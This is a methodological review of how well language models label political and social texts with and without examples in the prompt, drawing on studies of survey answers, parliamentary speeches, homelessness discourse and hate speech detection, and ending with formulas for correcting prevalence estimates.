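Identical prompts can produce different labels even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always choose the most probable next word. When Gunes and colleagues repeated requests about survey answers at this setting, some labels changed, and the amount of change depended on the model and the prompt. Dwivedi and Soni assumed that identical prompts always get identical answers at temperature zero. A likely cause of the variation is tiny rounding differences in the provider's hardware, which can affect which of two almost equally probable words the model chooses. Researchers have more control over this when they run a model on their own machines.

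Rewording a prompt can matter more than adding examples. Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, had Llama models decide whether a sentence argues for a position, against it or neither. The smallest model, with about 1 billion parameters, was 51.8% accurate with one zero-shot wording, and adding three examples raised its accuracy by 3.3 points. Its average accuracy over four zero-shot wordings was 36.6%.

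Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, propose a score for this kind of sensitivity. It measures how well a model's labels agree across repeated runs of one prompt and across different wordings with the same meaning. They applied it to six datasets, generating about 3.1 million labels, and released software that automates the procedure.

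In *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024), Törnberg suggests running several paraphrases of a prompt on part of the data and using Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the labels agree. Alpha is defined as α = 1 − Do / De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected if the same labels were shuffled at random. Alpha has the same scale as kappa.

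Researchers should calculate Krippendorff's alpha for each category. Suppose two prompt wordings each tag 5 of 200 posts as "not in my backyard", but only 2 of those posts are the same. The wordings agree on 194 posts, or 97%, even though 3 of the 5 posts tagged by each wording are not tagged by the other. The observed disagreement (Do) is 0.03 and the disagreement expected by chance (De) is 0.049, so alpha (1 − Do/De) is only 0.39.

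A fair comparison needs several wordings of both prompts. If F1 ranges from 0.55 to 0.63 across wordings of the zero-shot prompt, a single few-shot score of 0.60 is no evidence that examples help or harm.

### Six open models on four political tasks

McLaren and colleagues tested six publicly downloadable models with 20 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote the codebooks in advance and didn't change any definition or example after seeing a model's output. The few-shot prompts took their examples from the codebooks.

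| Task | Texts | Labels | Effect of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of proposals in EU finance ministers' debates | 1,110 contributions | Five-step scale | Little change |
| Climate distance in European Parliament speeches | 1,037 sentences | Three linked questions | Most models gained |
| Tone of US economic news | 420 article openings | Positive or negative | Little change for most models |
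| Policy topic of New Zealand parliamentary speeches | 4,165 speeches | Eight topics | Several small losses |

Averaged over the four tasks, adding examples to the prompt raised macro-F1 by about 0.05 for DeepSeek R1 and slightly for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3's score hardly changed. Qwen 3 and GPT OSS, which had the best average scores without examples, lost about 0.03 and 0.04. The choice of model mattered more than adding examples, with a gap of over 0.15 between the best and worst models, and a different model led on each task.

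In the climate task, the model labels whether a sentence mentions environmental impacts, whether those impacts are specific or universal, and whether the specific ones are near or distant. DeepSeek R1's score on this task rose from about 0.39 without examples to 0.68 with them. If the four tasks count equally, that rise alone adds about 0.07 to the model's average. The average rose by only 0.05, so its scores on the other three tasks must have fallen slightly overall.

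McLaren and colleagues suggest that worked examples clarified the logic of the linked questions. The choice of examples may matter just as much. The team developed these examples over several rounds of human coding to settle recurring disagreements, so they show where the categories' boundaries lie. This fits the Bayesian argument for borderline examples. But GPT OSS did worse on the same task with the same examples, and the study didn't test clear-cut examples for comparison.

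Part of DeepSeek's gain may also come from following the answer format more closely. Without examples, it was one of the two models that most often ignored the instruction to return only a label. With examples, it used less energy, which could mean it wrote shorter answers.

The results come from one run per condition, at temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0, without confidence intervals. Only about 112 sentences mention environmental impacts, and the near-or-distant question applies to about 45 of them. DeepSeek's rise of 0.29 is probably too large to be chance, even with so few sentences. Average changes of 0.03 to 0.05 are much less certain.

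Two popular additions to few-shot prompts also had unpredictable effects. Telling Llama 3.1 to act as an expert political scientist cut its score on the climate task from 0.57 to 0.23. Asking it to reason step by step raised the score from 0.57 to 0.64, but the same request cut DeepSeek's score on economic news from 0.71 to 0.47.

McLaren and colleagues turn their results into a recommended order of decisions:

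1. Shortlist two or three families of models that fit the budget, hardware and schedule.
2. Run them with a plain zero-shot prompt on a few hundred human-labelled texts that cover all the categories.
3. Choose the model that does best on this task, whatever its ranking elsewhere.
4. Test examples on that model, unless its score is already good enough.
5. Try expert roles or step-by-step reasoning only if the score is still too low.

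This order could eliminate a model that would have been the best with examples, but the available results suggest that the loss in score is usually small. On the climate task, Qwen 3 scored above 0.7 without examples, so DeepSeek wouldn't have overtaken it even after its large gain. On Dwivedi and Soni's news articles, this order would have led to choosing Llama 3.3 70B with no examples, which scored 0.91, instead of Gemini with two, which scored 0.92.

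Stopping at step 4 is riskier for research on rare categories, because a good average score can hide a category that the model nearly always misses. A few hundred texts are enough to distinguish models whose scores differ by 0.15, but too few to detect a gain of 0.04 from adding examples to the prompt.

### What else is in the prompt

Gunes and colleagues tested every combination of definitions, extra notes and examples on their bill titles and survey answers. In the survey task, the models labelled Americans' answers about the country's most important problem as emotional or neutral. The table shows accuracy without examples, then with them, when the models labelled one text per request.

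| Rest of the prompt | Bills, GPT-4o | Bills, Gemini | Survey, GPT-4o | Survey, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category names only | 68.9 → 69.7 | 71.1 → 72.6 | 72.4 → 89.3 | 48.6 → 75.2 |
| Names and notes | 72.4 → 71.6 | 74.8 → 75.2 | 79.4 → 88.5 | 64.7 → 73.5 |
| Names and definitions | 75.4 → 74.6 | 75.2 → 76.3 | 88.1 → 87.3 | 71.1 → 82.5 |
| Names, notes and definitions | 75.8 → 76.2 | 77.6 → 77.1 | 87.3 → 88.6 | 79.0 → 88.8 |

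For bill titles, examples never changed accuracy by more than 1.5 points. Adding definitions to a prompt with only the topic names raised accuracy by 6.5 points for GPT-4o and 4.1 for Gemini. A definition can list what a broad topic such as "government operations" covers, while the few-shot prompts had only about two titles per topic, too few to show everything in it.

For the survey answers, adding examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 16.9 points when the prompt gave only the category names. When the prompt also had a definition, adding examples lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. The definition was short but included sample phrases, such as "feel threatened", so it already served some of the same purpose as the examples. With the same definition, examples still raised Gemini's accuracy by 11.4 points.

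A study that compares a bare zero-shot prompt with a few-shot one will tend to exaggerate the value of examples. The zero-shot prompt should contain the best definitions available, since a researcher with a codebook already has them.

The number of texts per request can matter even more than examples. With only the category names and no examples, Gemini's accuracy on the survey answers rose from 48.6% for single answers to 87.7% when it labelled 300 at a time. Having many answers in one request may have helped it judge which ones were unusually emotional. GPT-4o was sometimes less accurate with larger batches. With definitions but no notes or examples, its accuracy fell from 88.1% for single answers to 78.0% for batches of 300.

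Large batches can also raise accuracy while making the estimate of prevalence worse. When Gemini had definitions and notes but no examples, moving from single answers to batches of 300 raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 84.5% but lowered its recall for emotional answers from 90% to 43%. The published precision and recall imply that it labelled about 40% of the answers emotional when given them one at a time and about 12% in batches of 300, compared with about 24% in the human labels.

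When texts are batched, the label of one text can also depend on the others in the request. A post from a city with many shelter disputes might get a different label in a batch of posts from that city than in a mixed batch. Researchers who use batches should mix the groups they plan to compare, and use the same batches for every prompt they compare.

### Where examples lowered scores

In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026) had six models judge how trustworthy, sociable and competent a post makes its target seem. The targets included Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, women and religious people. The test set had about 330 of the study's 1,633 post-target pairs. The models labelled these pairs on a seven-step scale, given either no examples or eight or nine, and then using three broad labels (low, neutral and high), given either no examples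 or five.

The researchers conclude that few-shot prompts "consistently underperform" zero-shot ones. That conclusion holds better for the broad labels than for the seven-step scale. With the broad labels, weighted F1, which counts common labels more heavily, fell in 11 of 12 comparisons for trust and sociability and did not change in the other. GPT-4o's F1 for trust, for example, fell from 0.78 to 0.71. On the seven-step scale, F1 rose in half of the 18 comparisons. For competence, it rose for four of the six models, although their scores remained low.

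Ayesh and colleagues examined 102 few-shot labels that were far from both the human label and the same model's zero-shot label. Of these, 32 of GPT-4o's 39 and all 63 of Qwen 2.5's were neutral. The examples may have made neutral look too common, though the study didn't test this. The broad prompts had five examples covering all three labels, so at least one in five was neutral, compared with 5% to 10% of the human labels.

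Pietroń and colleagues compared zero-shot prompting with few-shot prompting, using three examples, one for each answer, on eight controversial topics. They took 200 sentences per topic from an existing collection of online comments on subjects such as abortion and the minimum wage.

| Llama model | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with three |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 51.8% | 55.1% |
| 3B | 61.4% | 57.6% |
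| 8B | 72.0% | 61.9% |
| 3.1 70B | 76.6% | 75.1% |
| 3.3 70B | 76.1% | 73.9% |

Only the smallest model gained on average. The effect also varied widely by topic, even for a single model. Llama 3.3 70B gained 4.7 points on abortion but lost 16 on the minimum wage. Pietroń and colleagues think three sentences were too few to represent the range of arguments on each topic. Because each topic had only one fixed set of examples, the results can't show whether other examples would have done better.

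The models also don't seem to have labelled exactly the same sentences under the two prompts. The few-shot percentages correspond to 197 sentences per topic instead of 200, presumably because the researchers took the three examples from the test sample and left them out of the scoring. This could shift the comparison by about a point in either direction, which matters little for the 8B model's loss of 10 points but makes the losses of the two largest models less certain.

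### Where examples raised scores

The largest gains in these studies were for Llama 3.1 8B on news topics, DeepSeek R1 on the climate task, and both models on the emotional survey answers. Gunes and colleagues also describe work by Bosley on the quality of parliamentary debate, which uses an intricate coding scheme with several dimensions. Scores there improved markedly with a handful of examples and levelled off at around 25 to 50. The studies where scores fell used only three to nine examples, so some of them may have used too few. But Llama 3.1 8B lost nearly all its gain on news topics between five and eight examples.

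Some of the enthusiasm for few-shot methods comes from work that uses "few-shot" to mean training a model on a small number of labelled texts. McLaren and colleagues note that earlier political science work consistently favoured few-shot over zero-shot methods, but one of the studies they cite fine-tuned a small model on about 500 labelled texts. Its results show that a few hundred labels can be enough to train such a model, but they don't show that examples in a prompt help.

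### Which explanation fits

Examples often help most where a model does badly without them. On the seven-step scale used by Ayesh and colleagues, adding examples raised F1 in seven of the eight cases where the zero-shot score was 0.25 or lower, but in only two of the ten where it was higher. Gemini, which improved on the survey answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which improved on news topics, also started from very low scores.

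Part of this pattern is a statistical illusion. Suppose two models would both average 0.60 over many runs, with or without examples. In a single zero-shot run, one happens to score 0.63 and the other 0.57. If both then score 0.60 with examples, the examples seem to have helped the "weak" model and hurt the "strong" one. To avoid this, a researcher can use half of the texts to identify the weak models and the other half to measure the effect of examples.

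The illusion can't explain gains of 0.30, but a low zero-shot score alone is still a poor predictor of how much examples will help. The weakest models on McLaren and colleagues' tasks, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, gained very little. On arguments, Llama 3B scored only 61% without examples and did worse with them.

The type of model explains even less about whether examples help. DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 and GPT OSS are all trained to reason before answering, yet examples helped the first and hurt the other two. The same model can also gain on one task and lose on another. Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.34 in macro-F1 from two examples on news topics but lost 10 points of accuracy from three on arguments. With a bare prompt, GPT-4o gained 17 points from examples on survey answers, but it did worse with examples on trust, sociability and competence.

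The climate results give some support to task structure as an explanation, since the questions there were linked and examples brought wide gains. But examples also helped with the emotional survey answers, which needed only one yes-or-no decision. McLaren and colleagues acknowledge that four tasks are too few to separate the effect of structure from that of the tasks' other differences.

The best-supported explanation is that examples help when they supply something the rest of the prompt lacks. The strongest evidence is that examples improved GPT-4o's labeling of the survey answers only when the prompt had no definition. This comparison is strong because the texts and the model stayed the same. The explanation also fits Llama 3.1 8B, which needed to see the answer format. It may also apply to the New Zealand speeches, where McLaren and colleagues suggest that the detailed topic definitions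 left little for examples to add. It doesn't explain why examples sometimes make labeling worse. Misleading label frequencies or unrepresentative examples could be the cause, but none of these studies varied the two separately.

GPT-5.2 is the newest model in these comparisons, but it is older than most of the models that Ibrahim and Zaki tested without examples. If newer models follow formats more reliably, gains like Llama 3.1 8B's should become rarer. Examples could still help newer models when a codebook's definitions leave a boundary unclear.

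## Comparing the prompts category by category: a study of talk about homelessness

Karr and colleagues ran six models on their human-labelled texts about homelessness, with a zero-shot prompt and again with five examples added. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 are large commercial models. Qwen 2.5 7B, LLaMA 3.2 3B and Phi-4 Mini are small open models that a city could run on its own computers. The table shows F1 scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the four sources (Reddit, X, news and council meetings).

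| Model | Macro-F1, no examples | Macro-F1, five examples | Micro-F1, no examples | Micro-F1, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.5 | 44.5 | 65.8 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.6 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 65.2 |
| Grok 4 | 30.1 | 34.3 | 48.7 | 55.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.3 | 32.3 | 42.7 | 56.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 16.2 | 23.2 | 39.4 | 36.8 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 15.6 | 23.2 | 27.5 | 43.3 |

Adding examples to the prompt raised macro-F1 for every model on every source, so by that measure examples look like a safe improvement. The two best models gained only about 2 points. LLaMA and Phi-4 gained 7 to 8 points but still scored lower than the other four did without examples.

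LLaMA's micro-F1, however, fell on all four sources. The largest drop was on news, from 36.6 to 28.3, although macro-F1 on news rose slightly, from 15.1 to 15.9. The two scores can move in opposite directions like this when a model finds a few more texts in rare categories but also adds many false positives in others.

### Gains in some categories, losses in others

To examine individual categories, Karr and colleagues assigned a label when at least three of the six models assigned it. The table shows the prevalence gap in percentage points.

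| Category | Share in human labels | Gap, no examples | Gap, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provide a fact or claim | 83.4% | −20.7 | −7.1 |
| Express own opinion | 53.4% | +13.1 | +19.5 |
| Harmful generalisation | 6.9% | +4.3 | +6.8 |
| Not in my backyard | 2.5% | +5.7 | +2.8 |

Adding examples brought the estimates for factual claims and "not in my backyard" closer to the human labels, but moved the other two further away. With examples, the vote would label about 14% of texts as harmful generalisations, twice the human figure. The change for this category is also the least certain, because it is the only one of the four where the 95% intervals for the two prompts overlap.

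The voting results don't describe every model. For each model, Karr and colleagues report the zero-shot gap and the average of the zero-shot and few-shot gaps. Doubling the average and subtracting the zero-shot gap gives an estimate of the few-shot gap. For GPT-4.1 on "not in my backyard", the estimate is 2 × 4.0 − 4.3 = 3.7 points. The table shows the published zero-shot gap, then the few-shot estimate.

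| Model | Fact or claim | Own opinion | Harmful generalisation | Not in my backyard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.8 → −1.6 | +6.0 → +8.0 | +10.6 → +9.0 | +5.2 → +4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | −6.5 → −8.7 | +7.7 → +13.7 | +12.0 → +7.6 | +4.3 → +3.7 |
| Grok 4 | −39.0 → −29.6 | −26.2 → −14.2 | −2.0 → +2.0 | +1.7 → +3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −28.7 → −17.7 | +29.8 → +20.6 | +37.5 → +16.9 | +37.5 → +17.3 |
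| LLaMA 3.2 3B | −55.2 → −55.0 | +12.5 → +20.3 | +9.4 → +30.8 | +15.7 → +16.1 |
| Phi-4 Mini | −73.6 → −50.2 | −22.6 → −10.2 | −2.4 → +2.4 | +16.6 → +12.2 |

Adding examples to the prompt barely changed how often GPT-4.1 and Gemini assigned "not in my backyard". Most of the vote's improvement probably comes from Qwen, whose gap fell by about 20 points.

For harmful generalisation, examples increased the vote's over-tagging but reduced it in the best models, GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen. LLaMA's over-tagging more than tripled, which would have pushed some texts over the three-vote threshold. A city using only GPT-4.1 would therefore be wrong to conclude from the vote that examples make the model over-tag this category.

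The results for the "own opinion" category are more consistent. Five of the six models assigned it more often when given examples, although this was an improvement for Grok and Phi-4, which had assigned it too rarely without them.

### Reconstructing precision and recall

Karr and colleagues don't give the vote's precision and recall for "not in my backyard", but the published gap and F1 are enough to reconstruct them:

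- texts tagged = positives + gap × N
- true positives = F1 × (texts tagged + positives) / 2

The zero-shot evaluation covered 1,708 texts, 46 of them positive, and was ten texts larger than the few-shot one. A gap of 5.7 points means the vote tagged about 46 + 0.057 × 1,708 = 143 texts. The whole numbers that reproduce both the gap and the F1 of 0.284 are 144 texts tagged and 27 tagged correctly. This leaves 117 false positives, the same number that Karr and colleagues report in a separate analysis, so the reconstruction is probably right. The other rows use the same method.

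| Prompt and voting rule | Texts tagged | Correct | Precision | Recall | Published F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, at least half the models | 144 | 27 of 46 | 19% | 59% | 0.284 |
| Five examples, at least half the models | 89 | 23 of 42 | 26% | 55% | 0.351 |
| No examples, stricter vote | 14 | 7 of 46 | 50% | 15% | 0.233 |
| Five examples, stricter vote | 7 | 4 of 42 | 57% | 10% | 0.163 |

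Under the half-the-models rule, examples helped mainly by reducing false positives from 117 to 66. There is no clear evidence that they changed recall, since the 95% intervals largely overlap (44% to 72% without examples and 40% to 69% with them). Even with examples, about three quarters of the positive labels were wrong. The human coders also found this category difficult.

Karr and colleagues suggest a stricter vote to reduce over-tagging. They report that requiring two thirds of the models to agree, instead of half, changes the zero-shot gap from +5.7 to −1.9 points. But the stricter vote misses 39 of the 46 positives, and F1 falls to 0.233. A city could estimate the amount of opposition more accurately this way but would miss most of the posts that express it.

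The paper gives identical results for four votes and five, and the 14 tagged texts probably belong to the five-vote rule. Karr and colleagues report elsewhere that 97 texts received exactly three votes and that 13 of them (13.4%) were positive. Subtracting these from the texts with at least three votes leaves about 47 with four or more, 14 of them positive. A four-vote rule would therefore have a gap of almost zero and an F1 of about 0.30. It would still mislabel about 70% of the texts it tagged and miss 70% of the positives.

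### What the false positives have in common

Karr and colleagues looked for words and punctuation that might explain the 117 texts that were zero-shot false positives. They compared these texts with the 42 positives and with 672 negative texts that none of the models had tagged.

| Feature | False positives | Negatives no model tagged | Positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words about housing or homelessness | 89.7% | 72.2% | 92.9% |
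| Question mark | 32.5% | 9.7% | 31.0% |
| Words about nearby places | 9.4% | 3.9% | 21.4% |
| Verbs of opposition | 8.5% | 4.0% | 16.7% |

They conclude that the models treat housing words and questions as signs of opposition. That is plausible, but the false positives have these features about as often as the real positives do. The models may have learned a real pattern and applied it too broadly. The lack of an opposition verb is also weak evidence of an error, because only 7 of the 42 positives contain one.

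To test the explanation, Karr and colleagues edited the false positives and measured the effect on a simple word-based classifier, not on the six models. Removing question marks had no effect, probably because such classifiers usually ignore punctuation. Removing housing words lowered the classifier's score for 74% of the edited texts, but adding words of opposition also lowered it for 62%. These results provide little evidence about the language models. A better test would be to have the same six models relabel the texts with the question marks removed.

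Some errors may occur because the models confuse an attitude the writer describes with one the writer holds. In one Reddit comment, the writer criticises people who resist new housing, complaining that everybody wants affordable housing but nobody will give up a house with a garage and a backyard. Five of the six models tagged the comment "not in my backyard", while the coders labelled it only as an opinion. The word "backyard" may also have misled the models.

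*Tackling Social Bias against the Poor* (2025) includes this distinction in its codebook, which divides tweets into hostility towards poor people, reports or criticism of other people's hostility, and neither. Adding three examples of each category to the prompt raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.59 to 0.63 but lowered Mixtral's from 0.60 to 0.59. Llama 3.1 405B and two other OpenAI models gained 0.02 to 0.05. None did better than a fine-tuned RoBERTa, which scored 0.64. Even examples that cover the distinction directly may therefore bring only small gains, though these averages don't show which categories improved.

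### Did the examples cause the changes?

Karr and colleagues list five examples for each source. The table compares how often four of the labels appear in those examples, in the human set, and in the few-shot vote.

| Category | Reddit examples | All 20 examples | Human labels | Vote with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provide a fact or claim | 2 of 5 | 75% | 83% | 76% |
| Express own opinion | 4 of 5 | 75% | 53% | 73% |
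| Harmful generalisation | 3 of 5 | 25% | 7% | 14% |
| Not in my backyard | 3 of 5 | 25% | 2.5% | 5% |

Label frequency in the examples could explain why the models tagged opinions and harmful generalisations more often, but not the result for "not in my backyard". Three of the five Reddit examples carry this label, compared with about 6% of the human-labelled Reddit texts, yet the vote assigned it less often with examples than without.

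The number of labels per example may also have mattered. The examples have 3.8 labels on average, while texts in the human set have 2.6, which could lead models to assign more labels. This would fit the increases for factual claims, opinions and harmful generalisations, but again not the decrease for "not in my backyard".

The examples of "not in my backyard" also fit poorly with its definition, opposition to local homelessness developments. Only one of the three on Reddit objects to a particular facility. Another mocks a request for donated pots and pans, and the third is a short insult about homeless people from someone who says they live in the area. If the models had learned the category's boundary from these examples, they might well have tagged more posts. One possible reason for the decrease is that other examples contain questions but don't have the label, which could weaken a link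 between questions and opposition.

The study can't separate these explanations because each source had only one set of examples. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, show how to do so. Using three political codebooks, they kept the example texts and their order fixed but swapped the labels of two categories, such as "protest" and "rally". The models' answers shifted towards the swapped labels, so the labels had an effect.

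Mishra and colleagues also gave each category another category's definition. Without examples, Mistral 7B's labels matched the new definitions for only 3% to 13% of texts, depending on the codebook, and the original meanings for 21% to 56%. When the prompt included examples labeled by the new definitions, models' labels matched those definitions much more often. A researcher could use the same approach for homelessness by removing "not in my backyard" from the example about pots and pans, leaving the rest of the prompt alone, and checking whether the category's prevalence changes.

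Other changes to the prompt can affect the results as much as adding examples. Karr and colleagues reran Qwen without examples, asking about one category at a time. Its gap for "not in my backyard" was +10.2 points with the definitions shuffled, and +39.9 with the definitions in their original order but without the instruction to act as an expert. Shuffling therefore seems to have reduced the gap by more than the roughly 20 points that Qwen gained from examples.

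The few-shot scores may be too high because Karr and colleagues took the examples from the human-labelled set and don't mention excluding them from scoring. Five of the 20 examples are labelled "not in my backyard". If all five were among the 42 positives and the models copied their labels, the vote was right on only 18 of the other 37, and its F1 on the remaining texts would be 0.30 instead of 0.35. Most of the reduction of 51 false positives would remain, since copying the labels of the other 15 examples could account for at most 15 of it.

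Karr and colleagues describe the examples as texts on which the coders agreed. But only four texts in the whole set have unanimous "not in my backyard" labels, so at least one of the five examples probably had only two votes.

The results give almost no evidence about how examples affect the "racist" category. It has only five positive texts, and one of them appears as an example in the prompt for X. Karr and colleagues leave the category out of their prevalence gaps for this reason, but it can still affect macro-F1. If a source had three racist texts, finding one of them with no false positives would raise the category's F1 from 0 to 0.5 and the source's macro-F1 by about 3 points, which is more than GPT-4.1 or Gemini gained on average from examples.

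### An earlier study of the same subject

Nine of the 16 categories in the homelessness study come from *OATH-Frames* (Ranjit, Joshi and colleagues, 2024), which studied tweets containing the word "homeless". Six people, including social work experts and coders they had trained, labelled the same 280 tweets. GPT-4 labelled them from written definitions, with no labelled tweets in the prompt. The table gives average F1 scores against the individual coders. The last column shows the scores after an expert reviewed GPT-4's labels and removed those that seemed wrong.

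| Category | Another coder | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media portrayal | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Solutions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Government critique | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Deserving or undeserving | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Harmful generalisation | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Not in my backyard | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

On "not in my backyard", GPT-4 matched the coders better than they matched each other. The scores varied widely between coders (standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.21), so the exact ranking is uncertain. But both homelessness studies found that people agreed very little on this category, which suggests its definition is a large part of the problem.

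The two studies also seem to draw the category's boundary in different places. Ranjit and colleagues include support for strict land-use rules, and their GPT-4 prompt adds clearing homeless people from a neighbourhood. Their experts also included a tweet whose writer had just discovered who leads the opposition to a local housing project. The tweet reports opposition, much like the Reddit comment about backyards that Karr and colleagues' coders left out. Examples from one study could therefore teach a model the wrong boundary for the other.

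GPT-4 also assigned too many labels in this study. Its average precision was 0.39 and its recall 0.64, so it assigned roughly 1.6 times as many labels as the coders did. Expert review raised precision by 12 points and took about 29 seconds per tweet, versus 187 for labelling from scratch. The experts only removed labels, so their review could not recover any that GPT-4 had missed.

Ranjit and colleagues read GPT-4's explanations of its mistakes and revised the definitions instead of adding examples. In one tweet, the writer told people to volunteer at homeless shelters, and GPT-4 labelled the tweet only as criticism of society. After the researchers added calls to action to the definition of "solutions", GPT-4 assigned that label too.

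They then fine-tuned Flan-T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, on about 8,200 labelled tweets. Karr and colleagues tested this model on their own texts. Its macro-F1 over the nine shared categories was 42.1, the same as GPT-4.1's with five examples. For "not in my backyard", its prevalence gap was +1.8 points, smaller than the few-shot vote's +2.8, but only 10 of the 72 tags it assigned were correct. Its F1 was 0.18, about half the vote's 0.35.

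Karr and colleagues also fine-tuned small models on GPT-4.1's few-shot labels for the rest of the corpus. The best model, ModernBERT, reached a macro-F1 of 35.2, compared with 25.5 when they trained it on human labels alone. They used half of the human-labelled texts to set a separate cut-off for each category and tested the model on the other half. Its gap for "not in my backyard" was then zero, but the test half would have contained only about 21 positives for that category.

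### Hate speech, immigration and demographic bias

*Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3* (2021) is one of the few studies to publish full counts for separate categories under both kinds of prompt. GPT-3 decided whether statements were racist and, in a separate task, whether they were sexist. About half of the statements in each task were positive. These figures follow from the published counts:

| Category and prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | Gap (points) |
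|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist, no examples | 58% | 59% | 0.59 | +1.4 |
| Racist, one example | 55% | 62% | 0.58 | +6.6 |
| Sexist, no examples | 53% | 79% | 0.63 | +24.5 |
| Sexist, one example | 55% | 58% | 0.56 | +3.1 |

Adding one example to the prompt made GPT-3 over-tag racism more and nearly stopped it over-tagging sexism. But its accuracy on sexism rose only from 54.6% to 55.2%, so it had mostly become less likely to answer "sexist" rather than better at recognising sexism. GPT-3 is far too old for these results to show how current models would perform.

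Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, used Llama 3 8B to label the main frame of immigration articles from 14 options, such as "economic" or "security and defense". On a set with 50 articles per frame, accuracy was 28% both without examples and with five, but macro-F1 rose from 0.19 to 0.24. Because every frame had the same number of articles, average recall equals accuracy, so it didn't change either. The examples may have raised macro-F1 by spreading the model's answers more evenly across frames, since a frame that is never chosen has an F1 of zero.

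A third prompt, which had the model compare possible frames step by step, raised accuracy to 36% and macro-F1 to 0.28. The model still labelled 17 of the 50 "policy prescription" articles as "political". Alonso del Barrio and colleagues consider such confusions reasonable because the frames overlap. When they gave ten of the articles to ten readers, the readers chose three to six different frames for each article.

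*Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains. Models had to identify which of nine kinds of group a text was biased against, such as groups defined by gender, race or religion. For each text, a search program chose five similar labelled texts as examples. With these examples, Llama 3.1 70B's macro-F1 rose from 55.7 to 73.2. Using ten examples raised it only to 75.1.

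The examples reduced the share of biased texts that Llama missed from 15% to 5%, but increased the share of unbiased texts that it wrongly flagged from 53% to 58%. Qwen 2.5 72B made fewer errors of both kinds with the examples. About 70% of the texts in this collection were biased, so false positives had a limited effect on Llama's scores. If only 5% were biased, about 8% of the texts Llama flagged would be biased, with or without examples.

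Similar examples can also raise scores without improving a model's understanding of the categories. Mishra and colleagues found that assigning the most common label among the closest labelled texts recovered 74% to 93% of the gain from such examples on two of their tasks. Randomly chosen examples lowered F1 in all 12 of their comparisons. Majumdar and colleagues drew their examples and test texts from the same datasets, so some of Llama's gain may also come from close matches. A researcher collecting posts about a new shelter would have fewer close matches.

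Examples can also reduce both kinds of error. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), GPT-3.5 identified hate speech in Urdu written in the Latin alphabet. With a few examples, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.83 and its recall from 0.81 to 0.90. This was a single yes-or-no task, so the results don't show whether some kinds of hate speech benefited more than others.

The gains were much smaller for the newer models in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), a test of reasoning about policy changes with five categories. With the few-shot prompt, macro-F1 rose from 0.420 to 0.445 for GPT-5, from 0.412 to 0.433 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.418 to 0.419 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kappa rose slightly for GPT-5 but fell for the other two. The few-shot prompt also corrected the models' estimates of how common each category was, so the examples may explain only part of these changes.

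## Using the labels in research: corrected estimates and decisions by category

Labelling errors can distort both estimates of how common a category is and comparisons between cities, years or platforms. Researchers can correct these using human labels for a random sample of the texts.

### How errors enter an estimate

A model's positive labels are a mixture of true cases and false alarms. Let π be the true prevalence, r the recall, and f the false-positive rate, which is the share of texts outside the category that the model tags anyway. Then

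observed prevalence = r × π + f × (1 − π)

For "not in my backyard", the zero-shot vote of six models in the homelessness study found 27 of 46 positives and wrongly tagged 117 of the other 1,662 texts, so r was 0.59 and f was 0.07. With five examples in the prompt, r was 0.55 and f was 0.04. The table shows the prevalence a researcher would observe if true opposition doubled from 2.5% to 5% of texts.

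| Prompt | Observed when the truth is 2.5% | Observed when the truth is 5% | Apparent increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 8.3% | 9.6% | 16% |
| Five examples | 5.3% | 6.6% | 24% |

With either prompt, a doubling looks like a modest increase. The formula multiplies any true change by r − f, which is 0.52 without examples and 0.51 with them, so a real rise of 2.5 points appears as 1.3 points. Adding examples brings the estimated level closer to the truth but doesn't make the observed change larger.

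The prevalence gap also depends on the true prevalence. With the zero-shot error rates, the gap is +5.8 points when the true prevalence is 2.5%, +4.6 points when it is 5%, and zero when it is about 15%. Above that, the model under-tags. A researcher who measured the gap in a city with 2.5% opposition and subtracted it from the model's estimate of 9.6% in a city with 5% opposition would get 3.8%.

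### Reversing the formula

Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for labels from language models:

π = (observed prevalence − f) / (r − f)

An observed prevalence of 9.6% becomes (0.096 − 0.07) / (0.59 − 0.07), or 5.0%, which is the true figure.

For rare categories, the corrected estimate depends heavily on f. The 1,662 negative texts in the homelessness study determine f only to within about 1.2 points either way. That alone makes a corrected estimate of 2.5% uncertain by 2.3 points either way. The study's human labels estimate the same prevalence to within about 0.7 points without any model, so the correction is mainly useful for texts that nobody has coded, such as those from another city or a later year.

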